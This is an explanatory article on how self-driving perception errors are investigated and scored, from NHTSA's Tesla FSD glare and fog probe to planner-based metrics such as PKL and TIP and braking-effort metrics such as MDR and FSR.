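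Tesla's public messages have also been less cautious. NHTSA quotes posts in which the company wrote that FSD Supervised "can drive in whiteout conditions" and its chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that FSD "can operate in all conditions". In another post, Tesla wrote that FSD can react safely to strange scenarios, "no matter how rare", because its fleet covers an enormous distance. NHTSA has asked Tesla whether each of these statements matches what the system can do. The crashes under investigation involve sun glare, fog and dust. A large fleet should encounter these conditions constantly, but frequent encounters don't help much if the software doesn't register them.

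Tesla began developing an update to the degradation detection system on 28 June 2024, the day after it submitted its report on the fatal crash. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. That is a weaker claim than preventing them, and it suggests that the update would have made no difference to the other six. When NHTSA upgraded the investigation, it did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. The agency has concerns about both the original system and the updated version.

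In April 2025 Tesla also announced "direct photon-counting", which it said eliminates degradation from glare. If this means the network reads the sensor's raw values instead of a processed image, it could plausibly keep detail that image processing would discard. It could not recover detail from a saturated pixel, and it would help less in fog, where much of the light from the car ahead never reaches the camera. NHTSA has requested a technical description and test results.

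Outsiders can check very little of this. Land Line counted 55 documents in the agency's file during the first stage of the investigation, and nearly all of them were redacted or contained Tesla's requests for redaction. One of the answers Tesla gave in 2025 has no public version, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025).

Another document, "Radar Saves Us", is known only by its title. NHTSA considers it particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. The Romanian technology site Playtech warns in *Tesla, pusă sub presiune de propriul document „Radar Saves Us”* that the title could be ironic or refer to one specific technical scenario, so it may not be an admission that removing radar was a mistake. NHTSA extended the deadline for Tesla's answers about this document and seven other requests to 23 September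 2026, according to its *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026). In October, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* still treated the investigation as open.

The number of crashes is uncertain too. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from uniformly identifying and analysing crashes with FSD engaged. The agency believes this could have led to under-reporting for parts of the period. The weakness under investigation may also make some of the relevant crashes harder to identify. If the software fails to recognise glare, the car's log will not label the crash as a glare crash, so someone has to notice the sun in the video or hear about it from the driver.

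Even with a complete count of crashes, calculating a rate would require knowing how far the cars drove in glare, fog and dust. Human drivers also crash in fog, and nine crashes among 3.2 million vehicles could be many or few depending on that distance. NHTSA has asked for the monthly mileage in each driving mode, but this will not show how much of it was in fog or glare. So although the crashes are good evidence of how FSD can fail, they are a poor basis for estimating how often it does.

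They also reflect older software. Tesla has begun to release version 15, which replaces every component of the driving network, according to *Tesla yeni yazılımını tanıttı* in the Turkish newspaper Sözcü. The company claims a 25-fold improvement in the rate of safety-critical interventions by drivers, but it has not explained how it calculated this figure. The new network may handle glare much better or have different weaknesses.

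### The same fog through a radar

Car radars typically use radio waves about 4 mm long. Fog droplets are usually far smaller, so they scatter the waves very little, and sunlight doesn't blind the receiver. A radar may therefore measure the distance and speed of a car that the camera cannot see.

Lidar supplies its own light and filters out most other wavelengths, so low sun usually affects it less than a camera. However, its infrared light has a wavelength of only about a thousandth of a millimetre, and fog and dust scatter it strongly. This weakens the return from a real car, and the fog or dust itself may produce returns that look like an obstacle.

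Radar has its own weaknesses. Playtech mentions reflections and misinterpreted objects, and says that engineers must combine radar carefully with other sensors. Radar also measures shape poorly, so it is hard to tell a stopped car from a metal sign or a bridge. If developers suppress returns from stationary objects to avoid false alarms, the system may ignore a stopped car at the end of a queue. The Tempe crash showed that a second kind of sensor prevents a crash only if the rest of the system uses that sensor's data well.

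NHTSA's definition of reduced visibility accounts for this dependence on the vehicle. It covers circumstances, such as airborne particles or light sources, that the vehicle "cannot clear" and that prevent the system from properly classifying objects or the path ahead. Ordinary rain and darkness may not count, since the car has wipers and headlights. By this definition, fog could be a reduced visibility condition for one car but not for the car behind it, so weather records alone are not enough to count such conditions.

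### Names without a scale

Engineers have standard terms for what happened in these crashes. In ISO 21448, a triggering condition is a specific condition of a scenario that initiates a system reaction, which then contributes to hazardous behaviour. The definition also covers reactions that leave the system unable to prevent, or to detect and mitigate, foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who stops watching the road. Because it includes the system's reaction, low sun can be a triggering condition for a car that relies on cameras but not for one whose radar keeps the vehicle ahead on the object list. (NHTSA's letter also contains the phrase "triggering conditions", but there it means the conditions that should activate the degradation detector.)

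ISO 34502, a standard for evaluating automated vehicles with test scenarios, divides critical scenarios into perception-related, traffic-related and vehicle-control-related groups. Glare is perception-related, another driver cutting in is traffic-related, and a gust that pushes the car sideways is related to vehicle control. A test plan can therefore include glare even if everyone on the road is driving normally. Real scenarios can combine the groups, for instance when a car reaches the end of a queue while facing the sun.

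Neither standard provides a scale for ranking these conditions, so an engineer cannot look up whether fog with 100 m of visibility is more critical than a sun 5 degrees above the horizon. Fog is measured in metres of visibility and glare in angles and brightness, and a common unit would have to reflect how each affects a particular perception stack. The product in the annex of ISO 21448 could combine such effects, but someone must first measure how often the system fails in each condition.

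A frequent condition that involves no dangerous manoeuvre can be critical for one set of sensors and almost irrelevant for another. In an invented example, a car drives 10 million km, during which it approaches slower traffic in strong glare 100,000 times and another driver cuts in dangerously close 1,000 times. With only cameras, the car misses the slower traffic in one of 10,000 encounters and mishandles one cut-in in 500, which makes 10 failures in glare and 2 in cut-ins. If the failures are equally harmful, glare is the more urgent problem. Adding a radar reduces the failures in glare to one in a million encounters, or 0.1 over the same distance, so the cut-in becomes more urgent. TTC would probably rank the cut-in first with or without the radar.

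NHTSA has asked Tesla for FSD's maximum detection distance in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare, along with the severity of each condition where Tesla knows it. For this single system, an engineer could use the data to compare fog and glare on one scale, in metres, by subtracting the stopping distance from the detection distance in each condition. In the fog example, the detector found a stationary car at 54 m, which leaves a margin of 15 m at 90 km/h and about 37 m at 60 km/h.

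However, this margin applies only if the hidden car is directly ahead. If the fog hides a car in the next lane, the detection distance may be just as short, but the error may do no harm unless the planner starts a lane change.

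## Scoring a perception error by how much it changes the planned path

If perception misses a car in the next lane because of fog, the error matters only if the planner would have acted differently with the car on its object list. To find out, engineers can run the planner twice, once with the true objects and once with the objects that perception reported, and compare the results. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020) turned this comparison into a metric, planning KL-divergence (PKL), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*. PKL measures how critical an error is without anyone having to decide in advance how much an object's distance or speed should count.

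### Planning twice

The planner in PKL is a neural network that Philion and colleagues trained, not the software of a particular car. It receives a map and the boxes of all objects over the past two seconds. It divides the area around the ego vehicle, from 17 m behind it to 60 m ahead, into cells of 0.3 by 0.3 m. For every quarter of a second over roughly the next four seconds, it estimates the probability that the ego vehicle will be in each cell. The network learned from 1.2 million car trajectories in the nuScenes recordings, so it predicts where a human driver would probably go.

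For each future time, the network calculates one distribution, P, from the ground-truth boxes and another, Q, from the detector's boxes. The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far Q departs from P:

D(P‖Q) = Σₓ P(x) · ln(P(x) / Q(x))

where x runs over the cells. PKL is the sum of these divergences over all the future times. If the detections are perfect, P and Q are identical, every logarithm is zero, and so is PKL.

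Two cells are enough for an example. Suppose a vehicle has stopped ahead, and in three seconds the ego vehicle will either be waiting behind it or have driven on past that point. With the true objects, the planner gives these outcomes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. If the detector misses the stopped vehicle, they become 0.2 and 0.8:

D = 0.9 · ln(0.9 / 0.2) + 0.1 · ln(0.1 / 0.8) ≈ 1.15

If the detector instead misses a car in a parking bay, the probabilities hardly change, say to 0.88 and 0.12, and D is about 0.002. Average precision gave the same score to two detectors that differed in this way, but their D values differ by a factor of more than 500.

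The calculation assumes that during those few seconds other road users do not react to the ego vehicle and it receives no new observations. But the next camera frame arrives within a fraction of a second and may correct the error. Short gaps in detection were harmless in Czarnecki and Kuwajima's braking model, but PKL would probably count every frame of such a gap.

### Near misses, fast misses and a car called Herbie

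Philion and colleagues tested PKL by removing five vehicles at a time from each nuScenes scene and varying which five. PKL rose when the missing vehicles were closer to the ego vehicle or moving faster, while the nuScenes detection score (NDS) stayed roughly the same. Half of NDS, the benchmark's own metric, is average precision, and the other half is based on errors in the position, size, orientation, speed and other attributes of correctly detected objects. The planner had learned from the recordings that near and fast objects affect where people drive, so PKL gave them more weight without being programmed to.

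Philion and colleagues also placed a phantom object at different positions and found that the most harmful ones were mostly on the path the ego vehicle was likely to take. In their ranking of real errors by MEGVII, a leading detector at the time, the worst was a phantom directly in front of the ego vehicle. It made the truck ahead appear to be moving backwards, so the planner predicted that the ego vehicle would stop.

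These results show that PKL matches common sense about distance and speed. Philion and colleagues asked people to judge cases in which PKL and NDS disagree. They added two different sets of artificial errors to each of 75 scenes. Each set had small shifts in position, size and orientation, a 5% chance of missing any object, and exactly one phantom object per frame. They chose pairs for which the two metrics disagreed about which set was more dangerous. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, watched both versions as two-second animations and picked the more dangerous one. The instructions called the car "Herbie" so that workers would empathise with it. The workers' choices matched PKL's ranking in 79% of 730 responses.

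The study used only cases where the two metrics disagreed, so 79% is not the rate at which PKL is right in general. The comparison may also have been slightly unfair to NDS, because it scores a whole dataset and Philion and colleagues had to adapt it to two-second clips. They doubt that all the workers understood the task. Some workers commented that Herbie had run into something, so they may have mistaken a detection error for an event on the road. Even workers who understood the task were judging how dangerous an error looked, without seeing what a car would have done.

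### Every nuScenes entry, scored again

Later in 2020, *The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics* (Guo, Caesar and colleagues, 2020) used PKL to rescore every entry in the nuScenes detection challenge. Two of PKL's three authors took part, so this was not an independent check. PKL ignores confidence scores, so the team first had to set a confidence threshold for each detector and class. The choice of threshold affects the score considerably. For Noah, a detector that uses lidar, PKL was 0.64 with a threshold of 0.5 for cars and 3.60 with one of 0.9.

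Across all entries, the rank correlation between PKL and average precision was 0.93, where 1 means identical order. Among entries with an average precision above 0.45, it was only 0.47. So the two metrics agree about which detectors are poor but often rank the good ones differently, and a manufacturer would be choosing among the good ones. Some of this drop is expected, because any two metrics agree less about detectors of similar quality. The correlation also doesn't show which ranking is safer.

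The results for rain and darkness are harder to reconcile with safety. A lower PKL is better. MonoDIS uses only a camera.

| Scenes | Noah: average precision | Noah: PKL | MonoDIS: average precision | MonoDIS: PKL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.30 | 1.79 |
| Rain | 0.56 | 0.98 | 0.28 | 2.52 |
| Night | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 1.22 |

At night, the camera-based detector's average precision falls to 0.08, yet its PKL improves by about a third. Guo and colleagues suggest that planning may be simpler at night because there are fewer objects, especially pedestrians. A detector that detects almost nothing does little harm on an empty road. But jaywalkers were almost never in front of any one car on Mill Avenue, and a car still killed one there. Guo and colleagues report the median PKL over all moments to reduce the influence of outliers. This is sensible for comparing typical performance,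 but a rare and disastrous error is an outlier and would barely change the median.

PKL also leaves out severity. For Noah it was 1.18 when the ego vehicle was travelling at 2 to 4 m/s and 0.26 at 10 to 12 m/s, although a collision at the higher speed would do far more harm. A car at a steady 12 m/s is probably on a clear road where its path is easy to predict, while a slower car may be about to stop, turn or pull away. Guo and colleagues point out that the planner's input does not include the route, so the planner can't determine whether to turn left or right at an intersection. They propose adding the route and the past movements of other road users to the input.

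### Large detours and small collisions

Li and Yang (2023), in *Transcendental Idealism of Planner*, object to the idea behind PKL because a changed path is not necessarily worse. A phantom traffic cone may force the car into a large detour, which makes the trip somewhat slower and less comfortable. An error that moves the path only slightly may steer the car into a real cone, which is a worse outcome. Passing an obstacle on the left instead of the right can also change the path considerably without making it any worse.

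This score can also miss errors that leave the path unchanged. If perception reports phantom cones on both sides of the car, the planner may choose the same straight path it would have chosen without them, but its calculation now includes a narrow gap that does not exist.

The logarithm in PKL also distorts the score. In the earlier example, the ego vehicle waits behind a stopped vehicle with a probability of 0.9. If faulty detections raise this to 0.9999, the ego vehicle will still almost certainly wait, but the divergence is about 0.60, more than half the score for missing the stopped vehicle. This is because the formula depends on the ratio of probabilities, and the other outcome's probability has dropped from 0.1 to 0.0001. Li and Yang found similar scenes in nuScenes, where the best action was to remain stationary regardless of the detector's output, but unlikely alternatives may have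 dominated PKL.

Their own metric looks at how the planner arrives at its choice. Many planners assign a utility U(s, a) to each action a in each possible state of the world s, with collisions, hard braking and delay lowering the utility. They then choose the action with the highest expected utility. If a* is the best action given the ground truth, its lead over an alternative a is

ξ = E[U(s, a*)] − E[U(s, a)]

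A perception error matters to this choice only to the extent that it changes ξ.

Li and Yang explain this with a cone on a road 6 m wide. Positions across the road run from −3 to 3, and a car 2 m wide is driving along the middle, so it will hit the cone if the cone is between −1 and 1. Driving on has a utility of −10 if the car hits the cone and 0 otherwise. Braking hard has a utility of −5 wherever the cone is. The cone is really between −3 and −2, so driving on is better than braking by 5. Perception places the cone between −1 and 0, which makes driving on appear worse by 5, so the car brakes unnecessarily. The error has changed ξ by −10.

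Now suppose perception places the same cone between 2 and 3, on the opposite side of the road. The position is wrong by 5 m, more than twice as much as before, but the cone is still out of the way and ξ does not change.

Li and Yang treat the probabilities of all possible positions as one vector, and a perception error as the difference between two such vectors. The difference in utility between two actions is also a vector, and multiplying it by the error position by position and adding up the results gives the change in ξ. Any error therefore splits into two perpendicular parts. The part that lies along the utility difference changes ξ, and Li and Yang call it the planning-critical error. The rest, the planning-invariant error, has no effect on the choice between these actions. In the cone example with the needless braking, the planning-critical part makes up a third of the error's squared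 length, and with the cone on the opposite side it is zero.

A planning-critical error can even be helpful. If a real cone is probably in the way and perception reports that it is certainly in the way, the lead of braking over driving on grows. The metric, which Li and Yang call TIP after the title of their paper, therefore records only losses. It compares a* with every alternative that the planner considers and takes the largest drop in ξ:

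TIP = minₐ (ξ with detections − ξ with ground truth)

TIP is zero if no alternative has gained on a*, and more negative the more one has gained.

Li and Yang, who work for the automated-vehicle company QCraft, tested TIP with a planner that the company uses on the road. In one recorded scene, a phantom vehicle appeared in front of the slowly moving car. The car was already braking gently, so its path hardly changed and PKL was small. But the braking would have become much more abrupt, with a jerk of 76.4 m/s³ instead of 0.72 m/s³, and the error counted as severe under TIP. When a detector was trained for 15 rounds, its NDS tended to rise until the end, but neither PKL nor TIP improved much after the seventh. A developer relying on NDS might have kept training without making the car drive any better.

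Ten drivers judged 258 pairs of scenarios containing real detection errors, again chosen because metrics gave conflicting results for them. The drivers' judgements matched TIP's results over NDS's in 82% of cases and over PKL's in 61%. The margin over PKL is modest, and the comparison comes from TIP's own developers.

TIP is better founded than PKL because it takes the cost of each action from the planner instead of inferring it from the shape of the path. But any error in those costs carries over to TIP, so if the utility function gives too little weight to a pedestrian's life, TIP will understate the seriousness of missing a pedestrian. A large drop in ξ also need not change what the car does. In a scene with two phantom vehicles beside the car, TIP was −61.7 although the path stayed almost the same. That error does no harm by itself, and the score is closer to a warning that a slightly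 larger error could change the planner's decision.

*On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Schreier, Renz and colleagues, 2023) provides independent evidence on path changes. The researchers connected 16 lidar-based detectors to the same planner, let each drive 36 routes in the CARLA simulator, and checked which score best predicted the number of collisions. The correlation was 0.91 for NDS and 0.90 for average precision, but only 0.77 for the average distance between the paths planned from ground truth and from detections. Giving closer objects more weight in average precision raised its correlation to 0.96. The study tested neither PKL nor TIP, and half of the detectors were less fully trained versions of the other half. Still, the result suggests that a score computed with a planner does not necessarily predict driving better than a score computed without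 one. Averaging over a whole route may partly explain the lower correlation for path distance, since many harmless shifts can outweigh one fatal error.

### One miss, two ways of braking

Every score of this kind depends on the planner. Li and Yang demonstrate this with two cars that travel at 14 m/s and fail to detect a stationary obstacle. The first car favours comfort and brakes at no more than 4 m/s², so it needs about 30 m to stop. The second brakes at up to 6 m/s² and needs about 20 m. For the first car, TIP rates a miss at 30 m as the worst, because detecting the obstacle there could just have prevented the crash. At 20 m, the first car would crash even if it detected the obstacle, whereas the second could still have stopped.

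That ranking is debatable even for the first car. Braking over 20 m would still end in a collision, but it would cut the impact speed from 14 m/s to between 6 and 9 m/s, depending on how fast the brakes respond. A missed detection at 20 m would then turn a moderate crash into a severe one. TIP reflects this only if the planner's utility function distinguishes between fast and slow collisions.

Developers can reply that they want a score that depends on the planner, because they know which planner their car will have and need to find the perception errors it cannot tolerate. *Check Your Blind Spots* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses this dependence while the car is driving. Its software runs a detector on a coarse copy of the camera image, inserts an imaginary vehicle at one position after another, and records where that vehicle would change the planner's action. It then examines only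 those areas, and the objects that justify the current action, at higher resolution. With a simple braking controller, the software chose the same action as a full high-resolution analysis in 97.5 to 98.7% of frames, using about a quarter of the pixels.

The sensitive areas depend on what the car is already doing. While the controller is braking hard, there are none, because it has no stronger action left. The areas also depend on the controller. Pham and colleagues switched to a controller that follows a curved path but kept the areas calculated for a straight path. The action then differed from the high-resolution action in 2.9 to 5.4% of frames, compared with 1.5 to 2.9% when they used areas calculated for the new controller.

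A regulator cannot use these scores to compare vehicles from manufacturers that use different planners. Li and Yang warn that scores are comparable only if they come from the same planner. If each manufacturer used its own, a planner that ignored its detections would achieve a perfect PKL of zero with any detector. Similarly, a manufacturer could halve all its TIP scores by halving every utility, without changing how the car drives.

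The regulator could require one reference planner, but it would then be scoring perception with a planner that no car on sale uses. Suppose a perception stack first reports a stationary obstacle at 25 m, and the reference planner brakes like the second of Li and Yang's cars, which stops in 20 m. The stack passes the test, but if the manufacturer installs it in the first car, which needs 30 m to stop, the car crashes. Testing complete vehicles avoids this mismatch, although a crash then doesn't show whether perception or planning was at fault. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) instead proposes doing without a planner and estimating how hard any vehicle would have to brake or steer.

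### When the planner doesn't read the object list

PKL and TIP both need a point between perception and planning where an engineer can replace the detections with ground truth. In a modular car, that point is the object list. An end-to-end network may produce no such list, or produce one that the planning part does not depend on.

Some of these networks learn to detect objects only as an auxiliary task during training. *Do Better Visual Representations Always Lead to Better End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2026) compares versions of one such network, TransFuser, trained with and without this task. The planning score was 83.6 with it and 82.6 without it. If removing detection lowers the score so little, developers have no strong reason to keep an object list just for testers.

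Even when a network outputs a list of detected objects, errors in that list may explain few crashes. Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*, tested two end-to-end networks that still output detections, SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive, in simulated collision scenarios. Each network had detected the other vehicle in about 96% of its collisions. A score based on missing boxes would therefore have registered no error in nearly all of these crashes.

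Seyam and colleagues plausibly conclude that planning is the bottleneck, but their criterion for a detection is lenient. It requires the network to report the other vehicle in at least half of the cases between 5 and 35 m, and does not check whether the reported speed was right. Uber's system would also have detected Elaine Herzberg by this standard. With a stricter threshold of 70%, the share of DiffusionDrive's collisions in which the other vehicle counts as detected falls to 89%, so missed detections could still explain only a few of them.

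The opposite also occurred with stationary obstacles, where DiffusionDrive failed the detection criterion in about 10% of runs but crashed in none of them. In these networks, the planning part uses internal features, which are long lists of numbers that the perception part computes from the images. The features may contain enough information to avoid an obstacle even if no box appears in the output. *Perception in Plan* (2025) counts the exchange between these features and the planned path as part of perception. Under that definition, engineers can no longer say clearly whether a failure was a perception error.

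The score still depends on the particular planner. Seyam and colleagues generated 50 dangerous scenes against each network and used them for further training. DiffusionDrive's collision rate fell from 37.5% to 19.2% after training on the scenes generated against it, but only to 30.8% after training on those generated against SparseDrive.

When an end-to-end network has no object list to manipulate, researchers can edit the images and observe how the planned path changes. *ExceptionDrive* (2026) inserts hazards into recorded scenes. Some networks drive straight into them. Others change their path a lot, but in the wrong direction or not far enough, and the paper calls path change and safety "related but non-equivalent". Li and Yang's objection to PKL therefore also applies to end-to-end networks.

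Editing images also introduces errors. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026), the editing software added a stop sign in an odd place and also deleted parked cars, so nobody could attribute a new path to the sign alone. Other clearly visible edits did not change the path. The network may not have registered the object, or it may have registered it and the object did not matter.

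Some recent networks describe their reasoning in words, but scoring this text in place of the object list would sometimes mean scoring something the car does not act on. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) tested three of these networks by removing objects from the images. The written reasoning correctly stopped mentioning the removed objects, but the planned path did not always carry out the manoeuvre that the text described.

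Editing an image also differs from PKL because it measures how much an object influences the path, by comparing the same street with and without the object. This is closer to object criticality. PKL compares what the network perceived with what was there. To do that in an end-to-end network, engineers would have to feed the ground truth into the planning part in a form it can process.

Seyam and colleagues built something close to this. They needed a fast stand-in for the whole network when generating scenes, so they trained a small adapter that converts ground-truth positions into the features the network's planning part expects. The difference between the path planned from the adapter's features and the path planned from the camera images could serve as a perception score. But the two paths already differ by more than 0.6 m on average in ordinary driving, about as much as the network's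 own path differs from the human driver's. The adapter also learned to imitate the features the network's perception normally produces, so it may reproduce some of the errors the score is supposed to find.

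## Measuring missed and phantom objects by the braking they demand

In *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, Sharang Kaul and colleagues at Volkswagen's software company CARIAD and the University of Freiburg calculate their metrics from positions, speeds and accelerations alone, without a planner.

This method scores missed objects and phantoms separately because the two errors cause harm differently. A car that misses a stopped vehicle keeps driving and may have to brake very hard once it detects the vehicle. A car that reports a phantom brakes unnecessarily, and the danger comes mainly from the traffic behind it. Time to collision (TTC) can be equally low in both cases, although there is nothing to hit in the second.

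### From a gap to a braking rate

For a phantom, the calculation starts with the constant deceleration that would slow the ego vehicle to the phantom's speed just as it reaches it:

a = (v − vₚ)² / (2 · (R − (v − vₚ) · t))

Here v is the speed of the ego vehicle, vₚ the apparent speed of the phantom, R the distance between them and t the reaction time, which Kaul and colleagues set at 0.3 s. If the ego vehicle is travelling at 8 m/s when a stationary phantom appears 25 m ahead, it covers 2.4 m before it reacts. That leaves 22.6 m for braking, so a = 64 / 45.2, or about 1.4 m/s², which most passengers would hardly notice.

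Gentle braking still slows a car a lot if it lasts long enough. False speed reduction (FSR) is therefore the average deceleration multiplied by the time the phantom lasts. In one nuScenes recording, a phantom stayed 20 to 25 m ahead of the car for 19 seconds. The braking demand never rose above 1.6 m/s², but FSR reached 7.2 m/s, or 26 km/h.

For a missed object, the calculation uses the object's true position and speed, and also its acceleration. Kaul and colleagues solve the equations numerically, but they reduce to

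a = Δv² / (2G) − aₒ

where Δv is the closing speed and G the remaining gap, both after the reaction time, and aₒ is the object's acceleration, which is negative if it is braking. The maximum deceleration rate (MDR) is the highest value of a during the miss. It has a cap of 10 m/s², roughly what tyres can achieve on a dry road.

The last term can make a large difference. Suppose a car at 30 m/s misses a vehicle that is 22 m ahead, travelling at 25 m/s and braking at 2.5 m/s². At constant speeds the TTC is 4.4 s, which seems comfortable. The car would need to brake at only 0.6 m/s² if the vehicle ahead kept its speed, but it needs 3.3 m/s² because that vehicle is slowing down. Kaul and colleagues found that 32% of 3,237 missed objects in nuScenes with an MDR above 3 m/s² had a TTC above 4 s, so a filter that kept only objects with a low TTC would have discarded them.

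The same term introduces noise because the acceleration comes from the difference between successive annotated speeds. An error of 1 m/s between two frames 0.1 s apart looks like an acceleration of 10 m/s². The worst miss reached the cap for every detector on both datasets, and some of these extreme values may come from annotation errors.

Drivers can also steer around an obstacle. Lateral evasion acceleration (LEA) is the sideways acceleration this would take:

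LEA = 2 · Δy / T²

Δy is the sideways distance still needed to get past, and T is the time until the predicted collision minus the reaction time. Two cars, each 1.8 m wide, need 2.3 m between their centres, including a safety margin of 0.5 m. If they are already offset by 0.7 m, Δy is 1.6 m. If T is 2.5 s, LEA is about 0.5 m/s², as in a gentle lane change.

### A recorded car does not react

These scores come from recordings, and researchers ran the detector afterwards, so the recorded car did not respond to its errors. FSR can therefore exceed any speed a car could lose. The highest value for a phantom car in nuScenes is 200 m/s (720 km/h), equivalent to braking at the 10 m/s² cap for 20 seconds, far longer than a real car would take to stop.

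Averaging can inflate FSR further because the average covers only the frames in which the phantom demands braking, but it is multiplied by the phantom's full duration. If a phantom lasts 10 seconds and demands 2 m/s² for one of them, its FSR is 20 m/s. Adding up the demand frame by frame would give 2 m/s.

MDR can also understate the danger. In a recording from Argoverse 2, another public collection of drives, a detector called BEVFusion missed a vehicle directly ahead for about 16 seconds. MDR was only 2.4 m/s², which Kaul and colleagues class as moderate. But both vehicles slowed and stopped during the miss, presumably because the recorded car's driver could see the vehicle ahead. A car that relied on BEVFusion alone might have kept its speed and crashed.

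### Three pipelines, two datasets

Kaul and colleagues tested three perception pipelines on missed and phantom cars and trucks. The first combined lidar detections from MEGVII with AB3DMOT, a tracker that links boxes from frame to frame. The second, CenterPoint, also uses lidar, and the third, BEVFusion, combines lidar and cameras. They report that 65 to 93% of errors fall below their chosen thresholds. Their counts for phantom cars in Argoverse 2 imply an even higher share, about 99%. A raw count of errors therefore probably overstates the danger considerably, although the share of errors below the thresholds depends on where the thresholds are set.

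The average MDR per missed car hardly differs between the pipelines, so the researchers also add up the scores of all errors. The totals for cars are:

| Pipeline | nuScenes: MDR (m/s²) | nuScenes: FSR (m/s) | Argoverse 2: MDR (m/s²) | Argoverse 2: FSR (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB3DMOT | 7,550 | 60,242 | 21,214 | 5,315 |
| CenterPoint | 8,247 | 39,955 | 16,419 | 12,025 |
| BEVFusion | 9,766 | 4,723 | 19,261 | 1,780 |

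On nuScenes, CenterPoint produced more phantom cars than AB3DMOT (40,172 against 36,239), but its total FSR was a third lower because AB3DMOT's phantoms lasted longer. On Argoverse 2, CenterPoint's total was more than twice AB3DMOT's. The datasets contain different scenes, and Argoverse 2 has ten annotated frames per second instead of two, which reveals many more short-lived phantoms. A manufacturer choosing between these pipelines by FSR would therefore choose differently depending on the dataset.

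The confidence threshold could also change the order. All three pipelines used a threshold of 0.1, but their detectors calibrate confidence differently, so the same threshold discards more detections from one than from another. Kaul and colleagues say it would be fairer to match the detectors' recall or repeat the calculation at every threshold, but they did neither.

### Which objects are in the way

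Neither braking formula accounts for whether an object is in the car's path. A separate filter has to determine this, and the choice of filter matters more than anything else in the method.

The main filter checks whether two vehicles could collide within 5 seconds. It draws an ellipse around each vehicle's predicted position and enlarges it over time to allow for steering, braking and acceleration. With a sideways acceleration of up to 2 m/s², the ellipse extends about 26 m to either side after 5 seconds, so it can easily cover the opposite carriageway. The alternative filter moves each vehicle's outline along a single predicted path and checks whether the outlines overlap.

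In nuScenes, the wide filter keeps 98% of the missed objects and 93% of the phantoms, while the narrow one keeps 2% and 1%. As a result, the number of missed objects with an MDR in the top two severity classes falls from 2,946 to 47.

Most of the difference comes from objects the ego vehicle would never have hit. With the wide filter, about 90% of the missed cars that MDR rates as critical were outside the ego vehicle's path, typically more than 20 m to the side. MDR scores an oncoming car on the other side of the road as if the ego vehicle had to stop for it.

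This also weakens the case that MDR identifies dangers that TTC does not. The 32% figure comes from the wide filter, so many of those missed objects were probably harmless. With the narrow filter, the rank correlation between MDR and an older metric of required deceleration rises from 0.30 to 0.68. Some of the apparently new information in MDR seems to have come from the additional objects included by the wide filter.

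The narrow filter relies on everyone moving as predicted, so it would drop a car that is about to cut in or a pedestrian at the kerb who is about to step out. Kaul and colleagues suggest, but have not yet tested, a filter that uses a map and could drop cars on the opposite carriageway while keeping those in the next lane.

They write that the scores are therefore suitable for screening candidates and finding failures, but not for certifying safety. An engineer can use MDR to choose which few hundred of 12,446 missed objects to look at first, but cannot use it to show that the rest are harmless.

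### No common scale

Even with a correct filter, the three scores could contradict each other. In one nuScenes scene, BEVFusion missed the car ahead in the ego vehicle's lane for 38 frames, or 19 seconds. The miss was as severe as possible under MDR, which reached its cap of 10 m/s², but safe under LEA, which was only about 0.5 m/s².

Kaul and colleagues read this as a trade-off between braking and steering. That reading seems too favorable to LEA, which does not account for whether the next lane is free. The car also could not have steered around a vehicle it had not detected. Two other missed vehicles in the scene, on the opposite road 4.3 m and 10.6 m to the side, also had an MDR of 10 m/s² and a safe LEA. Sideways distance distinguishes them from the vehicle that was in the way, but neither score does.

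Combining the scores would require someone to decide how much needless slowing is as bad as a given amount of emergency braking, because physics does not determine this. In the nuScenes totals for cars, that decision changes which system has the best combined score. BEVFusion is best if 1 m/s² of MDR is treated as equivalent to less than about 23 m/s of FSR, CenterPoint if the figure is between 23 and 29 m/s, and AB3DMOT if it is higher.

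A count of expected injuries would provide a common unit for missed and phantom objects, but an engineer would need to know how often a needless slowdown leads to a rear-end crash and how badly people are hurt. Braking demand accounts for neither, so a missed child and a missed cardboard box at the same distance have the same MDR.

The thresholds are conventions too:

| Class | MDR (m/s²) | FSR (m/s) | LEA (m/s²) |
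|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | below 2 | below 1 | below 1 |
| Moderate | 2 to 4 | 1 to 2.5 | 1 to 2 |
| Critical | 4 to 6 | 2.5 to 5 | 2 to 4 |
| Imminent | above 6 | above 5 | above 4 |

The boundaries for MDR range from comfortable braking to emergency braking. For FSR, Kaul and colleagues compare the top boundary with a criterion of about 3.5 m/s that Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme, uses for false activations of emergency braking. These reference points are sensible, but none is based on data about how often people are hurt.

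Small technical details can also change an error's severity category. If a tracker briefly loses a phantom and finds it again under a new identity, the method counts two phantoms. A phantom with an FSR of 4 m/s is critical, but it counts as two moderate ones if the tracker splits it in half, even though the car would brake just as much in total.

As with TTC, it also matters whether a score uses the worst moment, as MDR does, or the whole duration, as FSR does. In one nuScenes scene, a phantom that lasted 12 seconds with a braking demand of 1.46 m/s² has an FSR of 17.5 m/s, while another that lasted 1.5 seconds with a demand of 6.4 m/s² has an FSR of 9.5 m/s. Their ranking would reverse if FSR used the worst moment instead.

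The short phantom would probably be worse for the driver behind. If each phantom makes a car brake and the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react, the gap between the cars shrinks in that time by 1.6 m with the long phantom and by 7.2 m with the short one. The duration matters more for how annoying the error is and how much it delays traffic.

### Phantom braking on real roads

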